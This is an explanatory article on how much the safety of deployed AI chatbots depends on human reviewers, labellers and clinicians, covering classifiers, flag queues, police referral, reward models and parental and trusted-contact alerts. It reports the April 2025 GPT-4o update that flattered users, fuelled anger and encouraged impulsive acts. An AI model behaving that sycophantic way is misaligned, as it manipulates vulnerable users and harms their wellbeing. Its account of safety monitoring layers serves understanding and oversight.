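# How much the safety of deployed AI products depends on human review

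## Where people sit in the safety of an AI product

Companies that run large AI chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), try to stop people from using them to hurt themselves or others. Software does most of this. The language model behind the chatbot refuses some requests, and other programs scan conversations for signs of trouble. People do the rest. They read conversations that the software has flagged, hear appeals from banned users, occasionally decide to call the police, and rate sample answers that engineers use to train the model. Human review means a person reading a conversation, an account or a piece of content to make or check a safety decision. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much a chatbot's safety depends on human review, partly because companies publish little about it and partly because the obvious way to measure it is wrong.

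### The layers a message passes through

When a user asks a chatbot for help planning an attack, the first safeguard is the model's own behaviour, meaning what it does in the conversation without any other system acting. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it trains its models to refuse requests for help with violent tactics or planning, while still answering historical and educational questions about violence. A user in distress gets a local crisis line and encouragement to contact a professional or someone they trust.

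Classifiers run alongside the model. A classifier is an automated system, often a language model, that scores content for a type of violation. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes several classifiers that monitor a conversation at once, each for a different harm. All of them are versions of Claude with special instructions or extra training. When one detects an attempt to produce spam, for example, the system can add instructions to the model's prompt to steer the answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer altogether. ChatGPT has a similar layer. According to *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and it may also prevent the user from sharing the chat. A flag is a classifier result that marks a conversation or account for action or review, and a report from another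 user can also serve as one.

Account enforcement is based on a user's record rather than a single message. In its 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online services to publish data on content moderation, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's violations, sends warnings and can close the accounts of repeat violators. But according to the report, trained staff typically identified the individual violations that could lead to a ban, so a ban that looks automatic may rest on several earlier decisions by people.

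In human review itself, staff read a flagged conversation in context, then dismiss it, act on the account or escalate it to someone more specialised. A banned user can appeal, and in 2024 a person at OpenAI read those appeals. The last layer is referral, where a company decides on its own initiative to tell police about a user. OpenAI says it does this when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

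The model refuses to help plan an attack even when no staff are working, because people shaped that refusal months earlier by rating answers during training. A referral, however, requires staff to be at work to make the decision. As OpenAI describes the process, staff investigate and weigh the level of risk against structured criteria, with mental health and behavioural experts helping on difficult cases.

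Human reviewers may also work outside the company that developed the model. Many users reach Claude through another company's product, and Anthropic's *API safeguards tools*, a help page for businesses that build on the model, suggests that they set up their own human review. A count of Anthropic's staff would not include those reviewers.

### Three kinds of human work

"Human review" in a company's safety statement can refer to quite different jobs.

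Labelling comes before release. A label is a human judgement on an example, such as which of two answers is better or whether a message is a threat, and engineers use labels to train or test a model or a classifier. The examples may come from a product already in use. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, with the aim of making later replies better and less sycophantic. The ratings are used to improve the chatbot, not to decide what happens to the person who wrote the message.

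In live cases, human reviewers read flagged conversations and decide whether users keep their accounts and whether to report the conversations to the police.

The remaining job is checking samples of automated decisions. OpenAI's DSA report for 2024 says human raters periodically review the output of the company's classifiers to find areas where the classifiers perform badly. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older statement, says the company queues human reviews both to audit its automated systems and to decide edge cases. Before Anthropic releases a new model, other Claude models grade its test answers and people spot-check the grading.

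### What it means to depend on people

The useful definition of dependence is a counterfactual. Remove the people, hold everything else fixed, and ask which harms rise, how soon and by how much. For any one harm:

dependence after time *t* = (rate of the harm at *t* without the people) − (rate of the harm at *t* with them)

The timing of each job matters because it affects how soon harm would follow if the people doing it left. If the staff who decide live cases left on Monday morning, flagged conversations would pile up in the review queue, and by that night a threat they would have reported to the police might go unreported. If the labellers left, the current model would keep refusing the same requests, and the loss would show only in the next model or when users found a way around the current one. Losing the sample checkers would seem harmless the longest, because a classifier's errors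 would grow as slang and tactics changed, but nobody would be measuring them. We can infer these timings from where each job sits in the process, but the size of each harm has to be measured separately.

"Hold everything else fixed" also doesn't specify what happens to a flag that nobody reads. It could lapse, or the software could act on it automatically. A small example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters so much.

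Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000,000 conversations in a day, and 100 of them break a serious rule. The base rate, meaning how common real violations are, is 1 in 10,000. A classifier flags 90 of the 100, so its recall (the share of real violations that get flagged) is 90%. It also wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent conversations. Even this low error rate produces about 1,000 false flags, because nearly a million conversations are innocent. Precision, the share of flagged conversations that are real violations, is therefore 90 out of about 1,090, or about 8%.

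The reviewers in this example read about 0.1% of conversations, but that figure doesn't show what would happen without them. If unread flags then lapsed, nobody would follow up on any of the 90 violations that the classifier found. The model may still have refused to help, but nobody would ban the user or warn anyone. If the software instead banned every flagged user, it would ban roughly 1,000 innocent people a day.

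The share of messages that a person reads can also overstate how much human review contributes to safety. If the company had its staff read another 10,000 conversations picked at random, the share would rise about tenfold, to 1.1%, but at this base rate the extra reading would turn up one violation on average.

*Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019) describes a case from outside AI chatbots. Uber asks its drivers for a selfie and compares it with the photo on file. If a driver has shaved off his beard, the software may suspend his account. A worker, in the book's example a woman at her kitchen table in Hyderabad, then has a few moments to compare the two pictures before a timer runs out. By the book's figures, checks like this determined 1% of Uber pickups in the United States, or roughly 13,000 a day. How much that 1% matters depends on whether the software alone would lock out honest drivers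 who had shaved or let strangers drive on someone else's account.

### From content moderation to chatbots

Chatbot companies took over much of this arrangement from social media. In 2010 Sarah T. Roberts, then a doctoral student in Illinois, read a *New York Times* story about a call-centre company in rural Iowa whose hourly employees screened what users uploaded to large websites. Workers at a similar firm earned $8 to $12 an hour and checked pages of 300 images each for anything pornographic, violent or illegal. *Behind the Screen* (Roberts, 2014), a dissertation based on interviews with such workers, calls the job commercial content moderation and describes employers who kept it secret because they saw it as brand protection. By the time Roberts published a book, also called *Behind the Screen* (Roberts, 2019), there were more than 100,000 of these moderators, some of them screening thousands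 of items a day, and their work included training AI systems. After reading the book, Akgul (2019), in *Book Review*, tried to imagine what would have become of social media without them, an informal version of the counterfactual test.

Gray, an anthropologist, and Suri, a computer scientist, widened the subject beyond moderation. Their term "ghost work" covers the human labour, often deliberately hidden by companies, behind services that look automatic. Over five years their team conducted more than 200 interviews and collected tens of thousands of survey responses in the United States and India. One worker they describe, Joan in Houston, labelled pictures that social media users had flagged as offensive, and made about $40 in a ten-hour day. The book's main theoretical claim, the "paradox of automation's last mile", is that each time software takes over a task, its builders think of new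 uses that it cannot yet manage alone, so full automation keeps moving further off and people keep doing the remaining work.

Some of the evidence for this is out of date. Gray and Suri wrote about filters that could not reliably tell hate speech from sarcasm, and the language models now used as classifiers are far better at it. That improvement is consistent with the paradox, which is about work moving to other tasks. The paradox is less useful for predicting how many people will be needed, because new tasks for people could keep appearing while the number of people per user falls steeply.

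In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reported that OpenAI had used outsourced workers in Kenya to make ChatGPT less toxic. Until then, moderators had mostly removed what users posted, but this work aimed to keep a model from producing toxic text in the first place. Social media moderators also get complaints from people who see a post. Most chatbot conversations are seen by no one but the user unless the user shares them, so companies rely largely on classifiers to find the dangerous ones.

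### Three ways for the work to be hidden

"Hidden" runs through all of this literature, and it covers three complaints that are worth keeping apart.

Users may not know that people read their conversations. Cox, a reporter at 404 Media, judged that most of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users probably do not realise it, and a person who works with the prompts agreed. Neither based this on a survey, though it is plausible. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users this, and pointed to a help page only after the story ran. Google's Gemini includes a notice that people review some saved chats. Users who look can also find a mention of safety review on OpenAI's public page *Transparency & content moderation*, which the company updated in May 2026.

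Companies may not publish how many people do this work, and that same OpenAI page gives no number of reviewers. Large social media companies have to, because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to publish the human resources they devote to moderation in each language, as DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* (31 August 2026) announced ChatGPT's designation as a "very large online search engine", which brings it under the same part of the law. According to the Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, such services have six months from designation to publish a first report that covers their moderation teams, so ChatGPT's is due about the end of February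 2027.

That report may still lack useful staffing figures. The clause on staff numbers, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, names only very large platforms, although the Commission's guidance also applies the duty to report on moderation teams to search engines. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation covers ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, while the status of ordinary chat remains open. A count of the people who review search results would reveal little about who reads threats in chats.

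Finally, a company may leave people's role out of a safety claim. The overview to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) credits human trainers with shaping Claude's behaviour, but explains live enforcement through classifiers, image matching and user reports, and doesn't mention staff deciding cases. *Building safeguards for Claude* had earlier described enforcement as a combination of automated systems and human review. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes automated systems "supplemented by human oversight" but doesn't specify which decisions humans oversee. The overview and the cover letter are both short introductions to longer data templates, which may fully explain what they leave out. Still, this is the most serious of the three omissions for judging dependence on human review, because a good result that a company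 credits to its classifier may also depend on the work of several hundred people.

### A small remainder, or the gravest cases

There are two common positions on how much any of this matters, and they start from much the same facts.

One view is that the model does most of the safety work and people handle the small remainder. The volume of text alone makes this plausible. Anthropic's classifiers process trillions of tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), more than any workforce could read, and OpenAI reserves its in-depth investigations for "a limited subset of cases". If human review stopped tonight, nearly all users would notice no change, and the model would still refuse to help with bombs.

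Those who disagree accept the numbers but don't think they settle the matter, because the conversations that reach human reviewers are not a random sample. The earlier layers handle the easy cases, so reviewers get the conversations that software could not settle, including those where a mistake may lead to a death or send police to an innocent person's home. OpenAI says its staff read flagged conversations because automated systems may pick up signals of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance, which supports this view.

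Both positions can be true, since the first is about how many cases people handle and the second is about how serious those cases are. The disagreement is over whether software could soon handle the remaining cases too, which depends on how well it can judge intent. The second position is slightly overstated, because people see only the most serious cases *that the classifier flagged*. In the example above, ten of the hundred violations never entered the queue, so adding reviewers to it would not have caught them.

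## Human labels behind the model's own behaviour

Most chatbot conversations are never flagged, so their safety depends on how the model replies. Human raters helped shape that behaviour during training.

### From a rating to a reply

Labelling starts with a written guideline. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have stopped taking their psychiatric medication and finally feel free. The guideline might tell raters to prefer replies that take the feeling seriously without endorsing the decision. A rater then compares two replies and picks the one that asks how the user has been sleeping and suggests calling the doctor who prescribed the medication, rather than the one that congratulates the user on a brave step.

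No company could ask a person about every reply its model will write, so engineers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It gives each reply a number, the reward *r*. The standard assumption is that the raters' choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, so the predicted share of raters choosing A is 73 in 100. If 90 in 100 actually chose A, training widens the difference to about 2.2, which gives a prediction of 90%.

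OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next step, in which the chatbot itself changes. Engineers first fine-tune the model on ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. They then train it with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. After many rounds, the model tends to answer in the style of reply A, even in situations that no rater considered.

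Human labels can also shape behaviour in other ways. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, mention training the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, and training classifiers on examples people have marked safe or unsafe. They also cite research in which about 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough to fine-tune a model for a specialised task. A small group of raters, and any mistakes they make, can therefore affect a very large number of conversations.

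Perrigo reported in *TIME* in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had tagged passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech for the outsourcing firm Sama. OpenAI used the tags to train a classifier that detected toxic text. Some of the workers said the reading had scarred them. The classifier and the models around it are now several generations old. Sama stopped the work in early 2022, months before ChatGPT opened to the public, so the product relied on labels from people who were no longer doing the work.

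### Flattery, and the contractors of Project Lily

Users also label replies when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI added those clicks as a reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI later concluded that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The user in the medication example might well have given reply B a thumbs-up.

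OpenAI's other checks had mostly looked good. Its automated tests didn't measure sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. A few expert testers, whose job was to talk to the model at length before launch, said that it felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway, and withdrew it within days. Human judgement contributed to this failure, because thousands of quick approvals pushed the model towards flattery, but it also produced the testers' warning.

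Paid raters who follow a guideline can express disapproval where users often don't. This is a large part of Project Lily, the OpenAI programme in which hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's replies to real users, sometimes with the whole conversation in view. Leaked documents that Cox described in September 2026 show that the contractors correct flattery and train the chatbot to stop presenting itself as human. These ratings matter for safety because several lawsuits allege that GPT-4o's sycophancy contributed to users' suicides.

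The real conversations that contractors review can contain people's private information. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can get through. According to Constantin, reviewers can also see a summary of the chatbot's memories of the user above the prompt, which sometimes includes past uses and a likely location. OpenAI removes personal details with a model called Privacy Filter, and it reported that the public version had 98% recall on a standard test. At that rate, contractors would still see about 2,000 of every 100,000 such details in the prompts. The company uses a specially tuned version internally, which may do better or worse on actual chats.

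Other companies do similar work. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human review to improve its models. According to Constantin, it reads only the conversations of users who have turned the setting on, and removes account identifiers first. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it works with contractors to improve training data and limits the personal information they see, although they may see more on some personalisation projects.

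Consent affects which conversations raters can learn from. OpenAI's policy, *How your data is used to improve model performance*, allows personal ChatGPT conversations to be used for training unless the user opts out. Even after opting out, a user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down can submit the whole conversation for training. Anthropic's opt-in rule protects privacy better, but people who volunteer their chats may differ from people who are hiding a crisis. A change in the rules could also shrink OpenAI's supply of conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a proposed class action in which two users allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without consent.

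### What the clinicians did

A general rater may not know what a good answer looks like in a conversation about suicide or psychosis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the work of more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors, drawn from a pool of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. They wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts, analysed the model's answers, rated the safety of answers from different models and advised on the overall approach. OpenAI also used detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to train and score the model. These describe good and bad replies in each kind of conversation.

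Psychiatrists and psychologists then graded more than 1,800 replies, comparing the updated GPT-5 with earlier models. OpenAI also ran automated tests and estimated how much the model's behaviour had changed in real use.

| Type of conversation | Clinicians' grading: fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o | Automated tests: replies meeting the standard, earlier GPT-5 → updated GPT-5 | Real use: estimated fall in replies short of the standard |
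|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 39% (677 replies) | 27% → 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 replies) | 77% → 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% (507 replies) | 50% → 97% | about 80% |

The columns measure different things. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older one, while the other figures compare it with the version of GPT-5 from seven weeks earlier. The rise from 27% to 92% also overstates the improvement a typical user would have noticed, because OpenAI built the test from cases that its existing models were getting wrong. Language models graded that test, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The clinicians' figures are better evidence that professionals found the replies improved, though those clinicians came from the same network that had helped to define a good reply.

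The clinicians also disagreed with one another fairly often. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable or undesirable 71% to 77% of the time, and some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. Two clinicians answering at random would agree 50% of the time if each approved of half the replies, and 68% of the time if each approved of 80%, which is only a little below the observed range.

Disagreement among clinicians also limits how closely any automated grader can match their judgments. If two randomly chosen clinicians agree 74% of the time, even a grader that always gave the majority's answer would match a randomly chosen clinician at most about 85% of the time. A score of 92% on an automated test therefore shows that replies fit OpenAI's written standard, but not that 92% of clinicians would approve of them.

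### When the experts hold different views

Adding more raters would fix the clinicians' disagreements if they were only slips of attention, because random errors cancel out in an average. Jafari and colleagues tested this by having three psychiatrists rate the same 360 replies from four language models to invented mental health prompts. After a 90-minute practice session with the scales, each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity of possible harm, empathy, and how clearly the reply stated the limits of what an AI can do.

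The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. The eight factors scored between 0.09 and 0.30, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The raters disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about replies on attention deficit disorder, although clinicians have clearer safety rules for suicide and self-harm.

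Agreement can be "poor" on this measure even when raters give similar scores. The measure also falls when the replies are all of similar quality, because there is then little real variation for raters to agree about, and four capable models may well write similar replies. The raters' scores did not differ greatly. On replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, ratings were on average about 0.6 of a point from the group's mean.

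The pattern of the disagreement is harder to dismiss. On the factor about the limits of AI, the strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. The most lenient gave 170 replies a 4, and the strictest gave 163 of those a 2. Both gave coherent reasons in interviews. The strictest wanted the chatbot to state outright that it was an AI and not a professional, because it couldn't know how isolated a user was or whom they could turn to. The most lenient was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't pretend to be therapy. Averaging their scores for those 163 replies would give a 3, which neither psychiatrist believed was right.

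The same problem arises when a reward model is trained on comparisons. If half the raters firmly prefer a reply with an explicit disclaimer and half firmly prefer one without, the formula fits best when the two rewards are equal. The reward model then treats replies that raters disagree about on principle the same way as replies that nobody could tell apart. Other reward signals determine which kind of reply the chatbot favours, and one of them may be what users like. Jafari and colleagues recommend training methods that keep the disagreement in the data rather than averaging it away. This would preserve useful information, but the chatbot would still have to give the user one reply.

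More specific instructions do help raters agree, but they move disputed judgements from the raters to the few people who write the instructions. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used criteria developed with clinical psychologists and psychiatrists to assess replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Raters who were not specialists reached substantial agreement using these criteria. A rule on whether a chatbot must say it is an AI would probably also have resolved much of the disagreement between the two psychiatrists, but somebody would have had to decide which of them was right before the rating began.

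### Principles in place of labels

Once a guideline is specific enough for non-specialists to apply, a language model can apply it too. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method that replaced many human labels in this way. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it. Engineers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. Those choices train a reward model, as a human rater's would. In the original version, people still compared answers for helpfulness, while AI feedback covered harmlessness.

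With AI feedback, a model can compare millions of answers overnight, and nobody has to read thousands of descriptions of abuse. When the policy changes, engineers can edit the principle and generate the labels again, whereas a company relying on people would have to retrain its raters and wait for new labels. But AI feedback doesn't settle disputes like the one between the psychiatrists. It applies one side's answer consistently, so the disagreement no longer shows in the data.

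Companies that use written principles have kept human raters. Anthropic says it trains Claude with a constitution, human feedback and classifiers. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one 2026 model, the company says crowd workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour.

People also write the principles and supply the labels used to check whether an AI grader can be trusted. The psychosis researchers, for instance, could judge their AI grader only because they had first built a set of labels on which human raters agreed. The grader matched those labels well enough for them to call the approach potentially viable. Without such labels, a company can check whether two models agree but not whether they are making the same mistake.

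People also find hard cases, which is their least predictable contribution. The GPT-4o update passed its automated tests because nobody had written one for sycophancy. An AI grader with a principle against flattery could probably have caught the problem, but a person first had to realise that the principle was needed. Identifying such gaps takes far fewer people than labelling does, so losing a few experienced testers could do more damage than losing a hundred raters, although no company has published an experiment that tests this.

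### How long the labels last

A trained model keeps its behaviour after the raters leave, so at first it depends on their past work rather than on current raters. It depends more on current raters as the world changes from what it was when the earlier raters made their judgements.

A change of policy can make labels out of date in a day. When OpenAI tested the August 2025 version of GPT-5 against the new taxonomy, the model met the standard in only 27% of the hard mental health cases. OpenAI had defined the behaviour it wanted more exactly, and the earlier training didn't produce it, though the model itself hadn't deteriorated. The updated model was in use by 3 October, so retraining on a new standard can take weeks rather than years once the clinicians and guidelines are in place.

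Users' habits change more slowly. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it had seen less of only a year earlier. Tests and ratings designed around earlier uses would have revealed little about how the chatbot responds to a user who confides in it.

OpenAI needed its clinicians again within about seven months of the October update. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced revised policies and training for warning signs that build up gradually, including over separate conversations. In rare high-risk cases, a model now writes short safety notes about earlier chats. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when it should write a note, how much of the past to include and how long to keep using it. In internal tests on long, difficult conversations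 about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. Some of this work served a more ambitious goal rather than replacing outdated labels.

For some languages, the labels may never have fitted in the first place. Anthropic says the quality of Claude's output varies by language. OpenAI warns in the documentation for Privacy Filter that the filter may perform worse on languages and naming customs unlike those in its training data. When OpenAI tested the filter on an unfamiliar type of text, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 54%. Further training on a small amount of suitable data raised it to 96%. Spotting names and account numbers is much easier than judging a suicidal conversation, so this problem was probably easier to fix than most. If safety labels behave at all similarly, a company needs a modest number of the right people at short notice, including some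 who speak the language in question, more than it needs a large permanent staff of raters. But OpenAI still pays hundreds of contractors to keep rating, which suggests that it finds something worth correcting in ChatGPT's replies between major revisions.

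## The path of a flagged conversation

Raters change how a chatbot replies to everyone, but they can't act against a particular user. If someone seems to be planning an attack, a company needs staff who can read the conversation and act on the account. OpenAI's April 2026 statement on community safety describes how its staff do this.

### One conversation, step by step

A hypothetical user has lost his job at a warehouse. Over several evenings, he complains to ChatGPT about his former manager, asks when night shifts usually end and how to avoid security cameras, and finally writes that the manager will be sorry.

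OpenAI's automated systems examine both what a user writes and how they use the account. Classifiers and reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before answering) score the text. Blocklists catch specific forbidden items. Hash matching compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, so it can't detect newly written text. No person takes part in this step, which produces either a flag or nothing.

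None of the later steps happen unless the software flags the conversation, and it can fail to do so because each question looks harmless by itself. A crime novelist might also ask about shifts and cameras. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT had sometimes shown content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated how severe it was, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. A lower threshold would flag more people like the warehouse worker, but also more novelists.

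Once a message is flagged, a trained reviewer sees it with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time, so the question about cameras now appears next to the threat. The reviewer can dismiss the case, give it a low priority, find a violation or escalate it. Giving a case low priority can be risky because, if the queue is long, nobody may ever come back to it.

It is unclear how many flagged conversations reach a human reviewer. In April OpenAI wrote as though staff assess every one. Six days later it updated its public page on content moderation, which says only that its team "may review" flagged content. Since many flags are likely false, staff probably don't review them all.

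If the reviewer finds an offence that calls for a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and watch for new ones. For other violations it can send a warning, limit access or stop the user from sharing a chat, depending partly on how serious the violation was and whether the user has broken the rules before. A ban stops the warehouse worker from getting more help from ChatGPT, but the manager may be in as much danger as before, because the worker can still use another chatbot and OpenAI can no longer see what he is planning.

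For that reason, cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a more detailed investigation. Staff assess the overall risk against structured criteria, and they can refer a case even if the user never states a target, a weapon and a time. OpenAI's wording on referral has become firmer. In August 2025 it said it "may" refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to others, and by April 2026 it said it notifies police when the risk is imminent and credible. Investigators may mistakenly send officers to the home of someone who was only venting, or ban a dangerous user and tell nobody, as OpenAI did with the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada.

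A banned user can appeal by email and supply more information, and OpenAI reverses the ban if the appeal succeeds. Appeals correct only wrongful bans. A novelist banned by mistake will probably complain, but if a reviewer wrongly dismisses the warehouse worker's threat, nobody outside the company knows there was a decision to challenge. OpenAI has to look for those errors itself, for example by having a second person read a sample of dismissed cases.

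### Where other companies put people

Anthropic can warn users or close their accounts, and its classifiers can steer or stop an answer. Its older statement on misuse says that people audit the software and decide edge cases. This suggests a narrower role for human reviewers than OpenAI's April description does, although the two companies may differ less in practice than in their written descriptions.

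Microsoft is more specific about when a person reviews flagged material. It hosts models, including OpenAI's, on its Azure cloud service for businesses that build their own products. Classifiers rate the severity of harmful text and images, and a second system looks for patterns, such as a customer whose users repeatedly try to get around the safeguards. Frequent, severe and apparently intentional abuse gets a higher score. An AI model then checks a sample of the flagged material. A Microsoft employee may read it if the case is complicated and the model's confidence is too low, or if the automated check is unavailable.

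In Microsoft's system, people are a backup for an AI reviewer. The design suits repeated abuse better than a single grave threat. When Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the business customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before Microsoft suspends the service. If the warehouse worker had been using a shop's customer service chatbot hosted on Azure, Microsoft would email the shop, and someone there would have to work out which user had made the threat.

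According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, read a subset of chats. They do this to judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, and to deal with violations of Google's rules. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to the outside companies, and it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes their own copy.

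Users can turn off a setting called Keep Activity to stop reviewers from reading their future chats to improve Google's products, but this doesn't opt them out of safety review. Google still keeps their chats for 72 hours and uses them, with help from human reviewers, to protect users and the public. The same applies to temporary chats. A reviewer may therefore have only three days to find a worrying chat, though Google says it keeps some data longer to prevent abuse. Removing the link to an account also makes safety review harder, because a contractor who reads a threat in a single anonymous chat can't check whether its author made a similar one last week.

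### When the danger is to the user

OpenAI would call the police about a user who may attack someone else, but in August 2025 it said that it was not referring self-harm cases to them, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Referrals could also be counterproductive, because users who expect a police visit may stop mentioning suicide to the chatbot, which would then not suggest a crisis line. But the policy meant that OpenAI would call nobody to protect a user at risk of suicide.

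OpenAI has since created ways to alert people other than the police. *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explained how parents could link their accounts to their teenagers' and receive alerts. If the software detects signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews them. If the reviewers see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. The company accepted that some alerts would be false alarms and judged this better than staying silent. It was still deciding when to contact emergency services if a life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent. Doing so would be an exception to the policy it had announced a month earlier.

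OpenAI has extended its alerts to parents to cover cases where it has deactivated a linked teenager's account over violent threats (*Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, 2026). In August 2026, it added notifications about eating disorders.

Adults got a similar option in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user can nominate one adult, such as a friend or relative, who must accept the invitation within a week. If the software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained human reviewers then decides whether to send each notification, and OpenAI tries to complete the review in under an hour. The notification gives the general reason for concern but no part of the chat.

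ChatGPT warns the user first, which may prompt them to call a friend before a reviewer opens the case. The warning also gives someone who doesn't want help time to remove the contact, which users can do at any time. An hour may be too long if a person has already taken an overdose, and OpenAI says the feature is no substitute for emergency services.

Many users will never have this protection. OpenAI limits the feature to personal accounts, according to its help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, so a student who confides in ChatGPT through a university's account can't use it. People with nobody to nominate can't use it either. OpenAI justifies the feature by saying that social connection protects against suicide, so some people without a contact are probably at higher risk than the users it covers.

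For everyone else, help depends on the chatbot's reply. A model now writes short safety notes about earlier chats, which are meant to improve that reply without involving a reviewer. In OpenAI's tests of risk that built up across separate conversations, the notes and related changes improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations, so some contained mistakes. Better replies may well help more people than an alert system can, because every user gets a reply, but a reply can't send someone to help in person.

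### Two alerts in 450 prompts

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested the parental alerts in 2026. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from its Youth AI Safety Institute, covers more than 4,000 prompts. Testers ran one set of prompts in July and early August and repeated it after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers on 18 August. They wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents, and no parent received an alert. Fried (2026) reported in *Not safe for kids* that some of these conversations lasted up to an hour.

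A separate test produced two parent alerts across 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 251 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline number. One alert was about suicide and self-harm and the other about disordered eating. No further alerts followed when the sensitive conversations continued.

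One alert may cover a long conversation with many prompts, and a message can deserve a hotline number without being serious enough to justify telling a parent, so the ratio of 2 to 251 does not mean that the system catches fewer than 1% of emergencies. Even so, an hour of explicit talk about suicide seems like something a parent would expect to hear about.

In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were active. When a parent asks to link accounts, the company checks the parent's identity, which can take several hours. OpenAI has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once accounts are linked. Common Sense Media stood by its findings, saying that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours without an alert. Three hours doesn't fully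 rule out a delay of "several hours", but parents would reasonably assume that a control they had just set up was working.

The testers also noticed that alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. They took this as a sign that the system responds more to an account's history than to the severity of a message. They may be right, but OpenAI's explanation also fits, because accounts with weeks of history had probably finished linking. The linking delay is a much weaker explanation for why those older accounts produced so few alerts.

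Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which step failed. The link may have been inactive, the software may not have flagged the conversation, the case may have been waiting in the queue, or a reviewer may have read it and seen no acute distress. Hiring more reviewers would help only if cases were waiting, while a reviewer's wrong decision would call for better training or guidelines. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many of the test conversations its staff opened.

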